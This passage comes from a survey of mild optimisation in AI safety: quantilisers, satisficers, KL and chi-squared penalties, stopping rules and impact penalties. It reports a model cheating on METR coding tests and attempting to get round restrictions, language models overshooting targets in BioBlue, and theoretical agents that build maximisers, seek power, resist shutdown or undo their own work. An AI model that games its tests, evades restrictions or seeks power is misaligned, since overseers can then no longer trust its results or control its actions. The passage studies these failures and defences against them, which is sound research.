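where σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the cap on the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), loosening the cap can't raise the bound any further, and it increases the danger of exploiting the proxy. If p were 1%, this would happen at roughly best-of-35 with 600 comparisons and best-of-16,000 with 300,000. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. That is more guidance than designers had before, but nobody knows p for a real system, and the model assumes that gold scores are independent and normally distributed.

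This is good evidence that a shortage of preference data still limits what optimisation can achieve, but weaker evidence about the fall after the peak, because the fitted formula describes only the peak's height. The researchers also used no human judges, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already collected instead of training a model. They cite work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. So the pattern is not limited to the GPT-3 models of 2022, but nobody has measured how steep the fall would be in the largest current models.

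### Stopping before the true reward falls

The curves suggest stopping optimisation before the true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in their reinforcement learning experiments. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at any given KL divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Outside such experiments, developers can't see the gold score, so they need another way to tell when to stop.

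In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that developers can apply while watching only the proxy. They first measured how often the problem arises in small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent must reach a corner without falling off a cliff. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

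The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so a fall was neither rare nor inevitable. That percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't indicate how often proxies fail in practice. The falls were smaller for agents that gave little weight to the future.

The explanation is geometric. We can represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and any reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction raises both. When it reaches a face, it has to travel along the face instead, which may lower the true reward.

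The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent's path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at a rate proportional to cos φ per unit of change in behaviour. In the worst case, the path makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward's direction, so the true reward falls if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ being less than sin θ. The agent should therefore stop once the proxy's rate of increase drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, the threshold is half the maximum. If θ is zero, the proxy is perfect and the agent can continue as long as the proxy keeps rising.

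In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule loses so much because it stops as soon as *any* possible true reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that people can end up with less true reward than if the agent had never stopped, and they recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

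The rule also depends on a judgement about human values. As well as the proxy and the agent's behaviour, it uses θ, an estimate of how far the proxy departs from what people want. If developers set θ too low, the fall can be as large as it would be with no rule. They could estimate θ by asking experts to judge some of the agent's behaviour, and one number is still much less to get right than a full account of human values.

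### Whether language models stop at a target

Other experiments test what a trained model does when its instructions give it a reason to stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulations. At each step the model read a description of the current state and its latest rewards, then replied with one or two numbers. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per test.

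In one test, each of two models had to keep a single, randomly fluctuating quantity near a target. Both mostly managed this, and they added nothing when the quantity was already high enough. They did much worse with two independent quantities, each with its own target. They often began well and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added, usually by 5 units at a time, until it was adding 325 in a single step. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target of 100. By then the penalty for overshooting was about 110,000 per step, while the reward for adding 325 units was only 325.

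In another test, the model had ten units per step to divide between two goals, and each further unit spent on a goal earned fewer points than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with totals of 110 and 120 and ended with 1,076 and 154. The test's formula gives about 254 points for that result, and would have given about 337 if the totals had ended equal. This difference excludes a separate penalty for imbalance, which reached 460 per step. Adding an explicit hint about balance to the instructions improved the results, but some runs still failed.

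The rewards in these runs penalised exactly what the models did, so a stronger optimiser of the same rewards would have behaved better. The failures look like runaway maximisation, but they didn't come from exploiting a flawed proxy. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied the pattern in their own recent answers, or fallen back on maximisation as a default, but they don't settle on one explanation. If copying is the cause, weaker optimisation pressure wouldn't obviously help. The researchers identified the failures by reading logs and report no overall failure rate. Many runs went well, and both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

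*SimulCost* (2026) gives more recent examples of models failing to recognise when a result is good enough. In this benchmark, language models choose the settings for physics simulations, and every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model got an acceptable result early but kept looking for the optimal one, despite being told explicitly that every attempt had a cost. In other cases the model stopped too soon, or chose a far finer resolution than it needed. These examples don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that stating a cost doesn't reliably make a model stop at the right point.

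### Agents that cheat on their tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered proxy exploitation when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

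The score on each task is a proxy for doing the work. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how it counts the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
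|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. Part of the difficulty is that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Even the lowest estimate assumes that METR caught the cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI also told METR of incidents outside these tests in which the model had attempted to get round restrictions.

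The results are strong evidence that the model exploited a proxy, but they don't show that less optimisation would have prevented it. METR didn't test versions of the model that had less training, or limit how hard the model searched for a solution. To test mild optimisation, researchers would have to vary the amount of training or search and record both cheating and honest successes. Limiting effort might even increase cheating if finding the expected answer takes less work than solving the problem. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating without any limit on optimisation.

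In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment in which optimisation produced no exploits. They left a 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and used an automatic optimiser to rewrite its instructions. Rewriting one part of the instructions, with a budget of 32 trial runs, raised the model's success rate on 134 simulated household tasks from 64.2% to 76.1%. The new instructions contained sensible habits, such as not repeating a failed action and stopping once the goal was met. On a simulated shopping site whose reward was easier to game, the optimiser found no change worth keeping.

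The success rate on the household tasks was lower with 64 trial runs (72.4%) than with 32. This drop is more likely to be random variation than the falling part of a Goodhart curve, because the score came from an exact check of whether the agent had completed the task, which left the optimiser little to exploit. Nguyen and colleagues didn't try a much heavier search on the shopping site, so we can't tell whether the small search budget is why no exploit appeared there.

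## Good-enough thresholds and random choice among good actions

Most of the experiments so far varied how long or how hard a system optimised. Designers can instead change the rule a system uses to choose, so that it no longer looks for the highest score. The simplest such rule is satisficing, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold.

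### Capping the utility or capping the demand

A cap on the utility function isn't enough to make a system stop. If utility is 1 when at least one car ends up pink and 0 otherwise, the system still maximises its probability of success. It therefore prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999, however many more resources it uses. According to Arbital, if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the system will use up all the energy it can reach.

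A penalty on energy could stop this, but then the penalty sets the stopping point, not the cap.

A satisficer instead applies its threshold to *expected* utility. Suppose a company needs 1,234,567 paperclips, and its AI system may carry out any plan that it expects to produce at least that many. Ordering an ordinary production run and turning a continent into paperclips both qualify. The rule doesn't rank the two plans, so the system's choice depends on how it happens to search.

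Two systems with the same threshold can get very different results if they search differently. In the example of the corrupted plans, one plan in 10,000 scores 10 but is worth −100. Suppose the threshold is a score of 0.9. A system that draws plans at random until one passes will pick a corrupted plan about 0.1% of the time, and the expected true value of its pick is about 0.85. A system that sorts all the plans and takes the top one gets −100. According to Arbital, systems face this choice between search methods throughout their reasoning, because taking the highest-ranking option is often just as easy as taking a random good one.

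### Reflective stability

The threshold also applies to plans that change the system or build a new one. If the satisficer needs a 95% chance of a pink car, it can build a maximiser that will raise the chance to 99.999999%. That plan meets the threshold, and the rule gives no reason to reject it.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A reflectively consistent system approves, on reflection, of its own way of making decisions, and a reflectively stable system also prefers it to the alternatives. A satisficer will accept building another satisficer, but it may accept building a maximiser just as readily.

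Forbidding self-modification wouldn't ensure that a satisficer stays mild, because it could still add optimisation to the world in small steps. Even a thermostat optimises a little, by pushing its surroundings towards a set temperature. Many devices fall between a thermostat and a full subagent in power, with no obvious cutoff for what to forbid. According to Arbital, a satisficer can be trusted to stay mild only if it runs fixed, known procedures that never maximise, and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

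### Targets with an upper limit

An aspiration-based agent aims for an expected result within a chosen range and rejects plans whose expected result is above or below it. If the range is 1.2 to 1.3 million paperclips, the agent rejects turning a continent into paperclips or building a paperclip maximiser, because either would be expected to produce too many. It also has no reason to make the result more certain, because its target is an average. This avoids a problem with a system that maximises its probability of having made exactly 1,000 paperclips, which can keep checking forever to raise that probability.

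However, an average within the range can still include extreme outcomes. An agent could reach an expected 1.25 million paperclips with a 99.9% chance of making none and a 0.1% chance of making 1.25 billion. The designers would have to add another requirement, such as low variation in the result, and then decide how hard the agent should pursue it. The agent could also stay within the range by creating a subagent that works as hard as it can to land inside it.

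### The quantiliser and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantiliser in 2015. MIRI motivated the idea in its announcement of her paper with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, b, which gives each action a probability and which people trust to be safe on average. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, so that

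Q(a) = b(a)/q

for each action a that it keeps, and Q(a) = 0 for the rest. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantiliser keeps just enough of its probability to make the total come out right.) With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base distribution allows.

The guarantee follows in one step. Let c(a) be the harm that an action does and that the utility function misses, with c(a) never negative. The quantiliser never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability, so

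Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. To limit it, the designers need only a limit on the average harm of actions drawn from b, and don't need to know which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant use the same reasoning to choose q. If the average error under the base distribution is 0.011, as in the example of the plans, and the designers can accept an expected overestimate of 0.11, they should set q to 0.1.

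In that example, with random plans as the base distribution, the results are as follows.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of picking a bad plan | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.08 | −0.015 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1.90 | −9.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10.00 | −100 |

The true value is highest, at 0.86, when q is about 0.14. Comparing nine plans and taking the top one gives slightly less, 0.81. Best-of-10 sampling and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 can both make an action at most ten times as likely as before, but the quantiliser achieves a higher true value because its ordinary plans average 0.95 rather than 0.91.

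A quantiliser can also search widely. Suppose a system draws 10,000 plans. Carrying out the top one has a 63% chance of causing disaster, while picking at random from the top 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues wrote that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on a system failing to discover some fact or strategy. The quantiliser doesn't rely on this, since it can find the bad plan and still choose it only one time in a thousand.

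No other rule offers a better guarantee than a quantiliser when the agent doesn't know which actions carry hidden harm. Suppose an adversary can place the harm on any actions, provided that the average under b stays at some level k. The adversary will do the most damage by putting all of it on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to b, and the expected harm will be k times that factor. An agent that wants to keep the factor down to 1/q, and to get as much utility as it can, should multiply the probabilities of its best actions by exactly 1/q and drop the others, which is what a quantiliser does. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, credits V Kosoy with the argument that quantilisers give the best lower bound in this setting. The setting requires the assumption that hidden effects are only ever harmful.

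The designers still have to choose q without seeing the right-hand column of the table. Demski and Garrabrant warn that accepting more risk will seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example, the score rises in every row.

### What happens over many decisions

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If a system quantilises at each of n steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose a market crash requires three unusual trades in a row, each with a base probability of 1%, so that the crash has a base probability of one in a million. With q = 0.1, each trade can become ten times as likely, and the probability of a crash can rise to one in a thousand. Over ten steps with the same q, the factor could reach 10 billion.

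Designers could keep the overall factor at ten by having the system quantilise once, over complete plans, but it would then have to commit to a full plan, or at least to a response to everything that might happen. They could also have the system quantilise less strictly at each step. With ten steps and an overall factor of ten, q would have to be about 0.79, so the system could discard only the worst fifth of its options each time.

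The problem is milder if harm arises separately at each step rather than from combinations of actions. The total expected harm then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, as it does for a single choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses this kind of assumption to extend quantilisation to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. Under that assumption, the agent can choose based on the current state alone, and an algorithm can find the policy in polynomial time, so the computation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, many serious harms, including a market crash, arise from combinations of actions.

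Long sequences also matter to whether a quantiliser is reflectively stable. Arbital sees progress here, because a quantiliser is not indifferent between keeping its design and rewriting itself as a maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant object that it has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a new agent. The formula partly supports both views. If the base distribution builds a maximiser once in a million choices, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000, a protection the satisficer lacks. But the quantiliser does not avoid building maximisers. If building one ranks among the best actions, the quantiliser does it a hundred times as often as the base distribution would, and over 10,000 such choices, the chance that it builds at least one is 63%.

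### A test in a small grid

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. Their quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random with equal probability, and stays there. In the terms used above, this agent is a satisficer.

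They proved a guarantee for this agent in worlds where it can stay in any state it likes and high rewards are plentiful, meaning that at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Let k of the N states be corrupt. At least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold and at most k of those are worthless, so the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − k/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), where k of the N states are corrupt. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent is guaranteed an average true reward of at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An ordinary reinforcement learner can miss almost all of the true reward under the same conditions.

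The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Everitt and colleagues compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard method that here took the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random moves, and with a "softmax" version, which chose actions with higher estimated values more often. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

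| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. Choosing at random, with equal probability, among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would earn 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilising agents came fairly close to these figures with two or four goals but did worse with one. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the threshold alone can't explain why the one-goal result fell from 0.378 to 0.049. Differences in how the agents explored and estimated rewards seem a likelier cause.

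Individual runs also differ widely from the averages, because each agent stays on the tile it picks. With four goals, an agent that chooses evenly still ends up on the corrupt tile in one run out of five. That is tolerable in a grid but not if the corrupt tile stands for a catastrophe. The method needs far more good options than corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues think this could hold for a well-known boat-racing game, where an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so an agent willing to give up that 20% could choose from many winning strategies.

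Whether random choice protects an agent depends on what the agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a corrupt one that looks slightly better. An agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks evenly between the two states will end up there half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way if most of them get their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues designed a more general agent to avoid this, but it has to estimate the value of every policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

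### Where a safe base distribution comes from

An even choice among tiles uses no information about human values, and it is safe in the grid because only one tile in 25 is bad. In a larger world, value-neutral base distributions tend to be useless. If a robot's base distribution is random movement, and a useful plan takes 20 correct choices from ten options each, the robot will find that plan once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. The best 1% of random plans will be little better than the rest. Making q small enough to find the useful plan would weaken the guarantee by a factor of 10²⁰.

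A useful base distribution therefore has to resemble competent behaviour, and the obvious source is a record of what people do. Their behaviour reflects much of what they value, including things they would never think to write down, such as not stealing the paint when they paint a car. The quantiliser can rank actions without this information, but its guarantee is meaningful only if the base distribution reflects those values.

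Even so, the limit and the objective needn't fail together. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher writing a reward function may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they themselves make often. Mistakes in the base distribution come from what people do, not from what they forget to say, so an AI system that copies people's caution about theft is protected even if nobody told it that theft is wrong. The post also points out that good performance is impossible to guarantee without some assumption of this kind.

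The protection is weakest against common faults. Suppose salespeople mislead customers in 5% of conversations, and misleading them increases sales. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 that ranks actions by sales may then mislead every customer. In general, a behaviour with a base rate of r can rise to a rate of r/q, so it can occur every time once q is as small as r.

Developers also don't have direct access to the distribution of human behaviour, so they train a model to imitate people from examples. In a situation the examples don't cover, the model has to spread its probability over actions that might be right, including some that no person would take. If people would take a harmful action once in a billion times but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can take it 10% of the time. The guarantee still holds relative to the imitator, but it gives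 little protection. Taylor and colleagues listed reliable imitation of people in complex tasks as an open problem separate from mild optimisation.

### The KL penalty as a smooth relative

Developers of language models already use a related limit when they subtract a KL penalty from the reward. If b is the model before this training and p the model after it, they maximise

E[U] − λ KL(p‖b),

where E[U] is the expected reward under p. The best possible p is

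p*(x) = b(x) e^(U(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for U and substitute it into the objective, which becomes λ ln Z − λ KL(p‖p*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if p = p*, so that is where the maximum lies.

Like a quantiliser, the KL penalty keeps a system close to trusted behaviour. A quantiliser has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its base distribution, or 4.6 for q = 0.01. But a quantiliser depends only on how actions rank, while the KL penalty responds exponentially to the size of their scores. In the example of the plans, the bad plan scores 10 and no ordinary plan scores more than 1.

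| Rule | KL divergence | Chance of picking a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 4.5 | 56% |

The two rules move the system about equally far by the usual measure, but the KL penalty is 56 times as likely to end in disaster. With that penalty, the chance of disaster is only 1.1% at λ = 2, and halving λ multiplies it by 50. No value of λ does better here than drawing plans from the base distribution, because even a slight preference for higher scores raises the probability of the bad plan enough to outweigh the gain from better ordinary plans.

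Capping the scores helps. If the designers treat every score above 1 as 1, a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 gives an expected true value of 0.80. But to choose the cap, they would need to know the highest score that reflects an action's true value, and they aren't given that outside an example.

The trouble gets worse if the base distribution has a heavy tail of scores, meaning that the probability of a high score falls only slowly as the score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* mentions that such tails can undermine a KL penalty. Suppose a fraction 1/s² of outputs score at least s, for any large s. A system could behave as before except that, one time in a million, it produces an output that scores at least a trillion. Its expected score rises by about a million, but its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most 0.000001 × ln(10²⁴), or less than 0.0001. If true utility is bounded, people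 gain practically nothing, because the system hardly ever does anything different. A tight cap on the KL divergence doesn't prevent this, because a small enough probability of a high enough score fits under any cap. A scoring program with an upper limit on its scores can't have a tail like this, but the example of the plans shows that harm is possible even with a limit of 10.

The chi-squared divergence is a stricter yardstick:

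χ²(p‖b) = Σ p(x)²/b(x) − 1.

It grows quickly when p gives a substantial probability to something that was very rare under b. The two rules in the table, which have almost the same KL divergence, have chi-squared divergences of 99 for the quantiliser and about 3,155 for the KL penalty. A cap on it also limits hidden harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected harm under p exceeds the expected harm under b by at most

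√(χ²(p‖b) × the variance of the harm under b).

This requires more knowledge than the quantiliser's guarantee does. The designers have to limit the variance of the harm as well as its average, and a very rare catastrophe can add a lot to the variance while hardly changing the average. The resulting bound can also be looser. For a quantiliser with q = 0.01 in the example, the chi-squared formula gives an upper bound of about 10 on the expected harm, whereas the direct guarantee gives 1, which is the actual expected harm.

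With a chi-squared divergence penalty, an action's probability grows in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. This reduces the damage from an extreme score but doesn't remove it. In the example, this penalty also fails to improve on the base distribution at any λ, because the probabilities still depend on the size of the score.

### Whether mild agents still tend towards power

A mild system might still acquire resources or resist being switched off, because both are useful for many goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that satisficers and some quantilisers, like maximisers, tend to seek power, by which they mean moving to states from which an agent can still reach many outcomes.

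The main illustration comes from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he turns left, but if he turns right he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions. A maximiser survives under four of them. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses with equal probability between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It is certain to survive under two of the six functions and has an even chance under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

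Averaged over the six, the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time, and so does the maximiser. An agent that picks an outcome at random does too, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Any rule that depends only on the utilities will give the same average, since shuffling the utilities treats all outcomes alike. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes that power keeps available, and choosing less aggressively doesn't reduce that number.

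The general theorem compares a small set of options, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. Each copy is made by swapping some outcomes for others in a way that leaves the full range of options unchanged. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of shuffling its values among the outcomes lead the agent to favour B over A as lead it to favour A over B. The theorem covers maximisers, minimisers, satisficers, best-of-k sampling and several other rules.

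The result's conditions matter a lot for mild optimisation. It counts shuffled utility functions and doesn't predict which ones designers will choose, and they don't choose at random. The decision rule must also be retargetable, so that changing the utilities can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. An agent that always does the same thing has no such tendency. Turner and Tadepalli add that the result is less worrying if an agent is retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes.

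For quantilisers, the theorem assumes a uniform base distribution over the available options, which nobody would want to use. If the base distribution comes from human behaviour instead, and people seize control of their workplace in one case in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so in at most one case in 10,000, however many outcomes seizing control would make available. The theorem is therefore an argument against a value-neutral base distribution. A uniform choice over outcomes gives the most weight to the actions that lead to the most outcomes, and a base distribution that avoids this must contain some information about how people behave.

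### Whether the limit costs too much

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents limited optimisation as a complement to better oversight. Developers use oversight to detect and penalise bad behaviour, whereas a limit is supposed to help even if nobody detects the behaviour during training. Google DeepMind doesn't expect such a limit to be worthwhile, because it restricts planning and execution uniformly. It acknowledges that refinements might reduce the drawbacks of the purest designs, and calls for more experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance.

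A quantiliser does apply the same restriction to every task, but the restriction hurts performance far more on some tasks than on others. With q = 0.1, its ordinary plans in the example average 0.95 out of a possible 1, a loss of only 5%. If a task needs a plan that the base distribution produces once in a million attempts, even a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find one at most once in 10,000. Arbital similarly argues that a quantiliser will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable as things stand. DeepMind's objection is therefore strong for research, where people may most want an advanced system's help, and weak for routine work such as painting a car.

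The objection also depends on what the extra optimisation would have achieved. In the overoptimisation experiments, optimising past the peak lowered the gold score, so a limit at the peak would have sacrificed no value as measured by the gold model. A comparison of proxy scores will always make the limited system look worse. A limit that reduces the value of every task can still be worthwhile if it prevents a rare disaster. If it removes 5% of each task's value, it produces a net gain when it prevents a loss of 100 times a task's full value in more than one task out of 2,000. Developers who trust their oversight will put the risk of such a loss below that figure, and those who don't may put it higher.

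A quantiliser needs less selection to find good plans if it has a better base distribution. If developers retrain the base model until good plans turn up once in 100 attempts instead of once in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can pick one nearly every time. But the retraining is itself optimisation, and the guarantee holds only relative to the retrained model, not to the behaviour that people originally had reason to trust.

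## How an impact penalty is computed

A quantiliser limits harm by keeping a system's choices close to trusted behaviour. An impact measure, used as the R in U − λR, concerns results instead. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, break such a penalty into three choices. Designers pick a baseline, meaning the state or course of events with which to compare the world. They pick a deviation measure, d, which turns the difference into a number. Finally, they pick λ. At each step the system receives

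reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state).

As Marklund and colleagues point out, researchers use this kind of baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well a system performs.

An impact penalty is attractive because nobody has to list every forbidden effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that could break a vase by taking the shortest path across a room with a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. Under a penalty, the second robot can still break a few eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, while the second or two that the first robot would save is too small a gain to justify breaking the vase.

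### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system started. It works well if nothing else changes the world. Otherwise the system is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, which gives it a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the system can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Researchers call this tendency to stop other people from changing things clinginess, or interference.

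The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the actual world with how the world would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalised for it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they imagined sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Later researchers mostly assume the agent has a "no-op" action, which does nothing, and imagine it taking that action at every step.

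However, the inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent reduces its penalty by undoing something people wanted it to do. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The deviation is 1 at each step when the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other, and λ is 1. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have been broken for the last 15 of the 20 steps. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone therefore loses 15 points and ends with 35. If it instead collects the 50 points and puts the vase back, so that the vase breaks two steps later than it would have, it loses only 2 points and ends with 48.

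*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, this baseline compares the agent's action with doing nothing, taking everything the agent has already done as given. Because some effects take time to appear, the comparison uses a model's predictions of what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing from now on. Rescuing the vase then incurs a single 1-point penalty. Leaving it on the floor adds no penalty, but putting it back would incur another 1-point penalty, because the vase would survive if the agent did nothing. The honest agent ends with 49 points and the offsetting agent with 48.

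*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it does not penalise inaction or penalise an agent repeatedly for one action. But the baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people would want. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, so closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty. They distinguish between undoing the point of the task, as in the conveyor belt example, and undoing something the agent did along the way, which is usually good, but none of the baselines makes this distinction.

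One proposed fix is to return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent has no reason to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might also outweigh harmful side effects of the finished state, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that the agent would gain a reason to avoid being switched off.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In a car on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. A driving agent with the stepwise baseline could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Designers would need a safer default, such as following the road, but they would have to work one out for each task. The look-ahead has a similar weakness. If it assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action, it can't account for the next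 action an agent needs to take to land safely after a jump.

### Comparing features of the world

Designers then need a way to measure distance from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that every action physically changes the world. Just turning an AI system on will eventually leave atoms everywhere in slightly different places. A useful measure has to leave out these differences but still count changes such as the system taking over a country.

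Their main proposal is to describe the world by a very long list of varied features. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible set of values for the whole list, the penalty is

R = max over V of | P(V given that the AI is on) − P(V given that it is off) |.

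The formula compares probabilities rather than actual outcomes because small causes can have large effects that nobody could predict. Suppose an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this changes his vote, which decides a close election. The AI changed who won, but it didn't make either result predictably more likely, so its measured impact is low.

The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the features. Designers must leave out any feature that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The hope is that with millions or billions of features, an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI already in control of the world could set every feature to any value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

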